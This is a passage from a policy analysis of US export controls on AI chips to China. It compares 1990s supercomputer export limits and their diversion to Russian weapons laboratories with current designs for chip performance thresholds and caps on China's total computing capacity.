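The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the government for Congress, found in *Export Controls* (1998) that the study offered no evidence for its claim that computers below the lower bound were uncontrollable, and no estimate of what controlling them would cost. The study's threshold for how many units were too many to track ranged from 200 to several thousand. GAO also found that Russia and China could not readily get computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions. Two years later, in another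 report titled *Export Controls*, GAO said it could not judge the 1999 increase because the government had not defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable". A regulator who wants to raise a limit can always say that control has failed, so the test is useful only if someone measures whether it has.

### Diversion to Russian weapons laboratories

Raising the computer limits did not stop diversion. Arzamas-16, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, began negotiating with IBM in early 1995. The US Commerce Department refused IBM a licence in October 1996, according to the Arms Control Association (1998). Three months later, Russia's atomic energy minister announced that the country had American supercomputers for simulating nuclear explosions. The Arms Control Association reports that they included an IBM system capable of 10,000 MTOPS and four Silicon Graphics servers with a combined speed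 of more than 4,400 MTOPS.

IBM's Russian subsidiary had supplied 17 computers without a licence. It pleaded guilty and paid an $8.5 million criminal fine, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *IBM East Europe/Asia Ltd. Fined $8.5 Million for Illegal Exports* (1998). Silicon Graphics later pleaded guilty to illegal exports to a Russian nuclear laboratory and agreed to a $1 million fine, the bureau announced. Russia refused to return the IBM machines, but after two years of negotiations it agreed to move them to a commercial computing centre in the same town.

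A higher limit could not have satisfied these buyers, because weapons laboratories faced a stricter limit than civilians and the government had turned them down. The 1996 change made exporters responsible for deciding whether a buyer was civilian. The number of computer export licences fell from 395 in the 1995 fiscal year to 42 in 1997, so officials saw far fewer sales in advance. GAO warned that exporters often lacked the information to tell civilian and military buyers apart in countries such as China. The same weakness appears in the AI chip cases, where sellers accepted what front companies said about themselves.

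Buyers could also get past the limits by adding processors. The Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Says "No" to Supercomputers for Russia's Nuclear Weapon Labs* describes an IBM machine that ran at 780 MTOPS as sold but could reach 7,000 or more with extra processors. GAO reports that the Stanford study *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998) discussed a proposal to judge each computer by the highest speed it could reach after upgrades. BIS could apply the same principle to AI chips whose link speed or memory speed a buyer can raise with software.

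### How well the precedent fits AI chips

The lower bound for AI chips is much harder to find than the one for computers. By the late 1990s anyone could buy a fast computer from an ordinary dealer. The best AI chips are also small and numerous, and they pass through many hands, which makes them hard to track. But Nvidia designs most of them, and China cannot yet make an equivalent. Smugglers got 660,000 H100-equivalents past the controls by the end of 2025, but prices in China rose sharply after the 2026 crackdown, which suggests that control is still possible.

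The upper bound causes more trouble, because a developer can train a frontier model on thousands of fast chips or on a larger number of slower ones. The Atlantic Council's *Why exporting advanced chips to China endangers US AI leadership* expects Chinese companies to link H200s into clusters that could rival Blackwell clusters, though at a higher price. The Institute for Progress found in December 2025 that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters mainly used chips from the H200's generation. A limit on the speed of each chip therefore makes sensitive work more expensive, whereas the computer limits of the 1990s were meant to prevent it.

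### Fixed and moving thresholds

A fixed threshold is the easiest to administer, since officials only need a chip's specifications. But the gap between the threshold and the best chip widens as the best chip improves, so BIS has to keep revising the threshold. A company that expects a stricter rule can stockpile chips before it takes effect.

Tying the threshold to the best American chip would hold the gap steady. If Nvidia's next generation reaches a TPP of 140,000, BIS would have to raise the limit that allowed the H200 from 21,000 to about 39,500 to keep the gap at 3.5. The B200 would then qualify on computing speed, but BIS would also have to raise the memory limit to allow it. The Trump administration has reportedly planned to sell chips "about 18 months behind" the best, according to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026). At recent rates of growth in TPP, a chip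 18 months behind has a gap of only about 1.9, while the H200's gap of 3.5 equals about three years.

A steady gap keeps the incentive to smuggle from growing, but it also means that every American advance improves the chips China can buy. John Moolenaar, chair of the House Select Committee on the CCP, has made this the main objection to any threshold based on American progress. According to the committee's *Moolenaar Warns Against Undermining US AI Advantage in Nvidia China Review*, he suggested a benchmark just above China's own chips in July 2025, reasoning that the H20 should be compared with what Chinese companies could otherwise get.

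A month later, Moolenaar developed the idea into a "rolling technical threshold" in a letter to the commerce secretary, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025). BIS would allow exports of chips that are at most marginally better than the best chip China makes at a commercially relevant scale. It would compare chips on TPP, performance density, link speed and memory bandwidth, using a yearly assessment by American intelligence agencies. The same threshold would apply to chips that Chinese customers use remotely through American cloud companies.

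Where this threshold would fall depends on which Huawei chip counts. Suppose "marginally better" means 10 per cent:

- Based on the Ascend 950, the limit would be a TPP of about 8,800. The gap to the B300 would be 6.4, and it would grow to about 16 if the next Nvidia chip reaches 140,000.
- Based on the Ascend 910C, the limit would be about 14,000 and the gap 4.0. But many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from Taiwan, so it may not count as a Chinese-made chip.

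The H20's memory would be acceptable if BIS compared it with the Ascend 950DT, but far too fast if BIS compared it with the 950PR. The H200 would be too fast in either case.

The best argument for this design is that it gives China little it could not make itself, while letting Nvidia compete with Huawei for customers. But it would do less to discourage smuggling, because a buyer who wants a B300 gains little from a legal chip that barely beats Huawei's. The one advantage would be supply, since Nvidia could deliver far more chips than Huawei. That supply is also a risk, because even chips no better than Huawei's would add greatly to China's computing capacity if Nvidia sold millions.

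Measuring several features at once makes it harder for a designer to cut one feature and keep the rest, as Nvidia did with the H20. Goodman and colleagues had noticed a similar weakness in MTOPS, which ignored the communication between computers that many military tasks depend on. But each added measure can restrict harmless products, and BIS has to update every measure as technology changes.

### Limits on total capacity

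Moolenaar's letter adds a limit on China's total computing capacity, at 10 per cent of the American total. In a second letter in December 2025, he repeated that total computing power matters more than each chip's efficiency (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). AI Frontiers proposes a similar but slightly looser limit, under which the United States would allow chips that match China's best widely available ones but restrict their number so that American capacity stayed eight or nine times as large as China's.

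A total limit deals with the tactic of buying many weaker chips, which no limit on individual chips can stop. It also puts legal sales and smuggling into the same calculation. Suppose the United States adds 15 million H100-equivalents in a year, so that a 10 per cent limit gives China 1.5 million:

1. Huawei makes 880,000, which leaves 620,000.
2. If smugglers bring in 480,000, that leaves 140,000 for legal sales.
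3. At the low end of Epoch AI's interval for smuggling, 431,000 would be left. At the high end, there would be no room for legal sales at all.

Moolenaar's letter defines China's total as domestic production plus chips sold to China, and does not mention smuggled chips. Leaving them out would allow 620,000 legal sales in this example and put China's real total over the limit.

The uncertainty about relative computing capacity is as large as the volume of sales BIS would be trying to control. AI Frontiers estimates that the United States has between 9 and 12 times China's capacity. A ten-to-one rule would stop all sales if the true ratio were 9 and allow many if it were 12. AI Frontiers also doubts that intelligence agencies are suited to this kind of commercial estimate, and points out that a mistake in a yearly figure would affect a full year of orders. Those chips would stay in use for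 years after the mistake was corrected. BIS could reduce this risk by releasing the quota quarterly and using the low end of the range until better evidence arrives.

Counting smuggled chips would also give Nvidia a reason to prevent diversion, because each smuggled chip would use up part of the quota for legal sales. BIS could create much of the same incentive without estimating China's total capacity, by subtracting confirmed diverted chips from the seller's quota under the January rule. Nvidia might then choose not to report diversion it discovers, so BIS would need to subtract less for chips the company reports itself.

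The November 2026 limit on remote access applies the same idea to individual data centres. It is easier to enforce than a national limit because BIS can ask one operator for its records. But it does not cap how many data centres may serve Chinese customers, so total capacity can still grow as more sites are added.

The table compares the designs.

| Design | Effect on the performance gap | Main way around it | What officials need to know |
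|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed level | Widens each year | Chips just below the level | Chip specifications |
| Level that follows the best American chip | Stays about the same | Large numbers of permitted chips | Specifications and release dates |
| Level tied to China's chips | Widens while Huawei falls further behind | Large numbers of permitted chips | What China can make, and how many |
| Higher level with a quota and fee | Narrows if the chips arrive | Smuggling to avoid the quota or fee | American sales, buyers and uses |
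| Several measures combined | Covers more kinds of work | Improving a feature that BIS does not measure | More specifications, each kept up to date |
| Limit on total capacity | None by itself | Smuggled or hidden chips | All the capacity China has |

Each step towards controlling China's total capacity, which matters most, requires information that is harder to get. The January rule already demands a lot of information, and *US Chips and China*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis, describes the licensing system as "administratively dense", with tests, certificates and lists of users for each sale. CNAS notes that the administration can also revise the rule or approve stronger chips whenever it chooses. Chinese buyers who expect a better chip to become legal soon may put off paying a smuggler, while those who expect a ban have a reason to buy whatever they can now.
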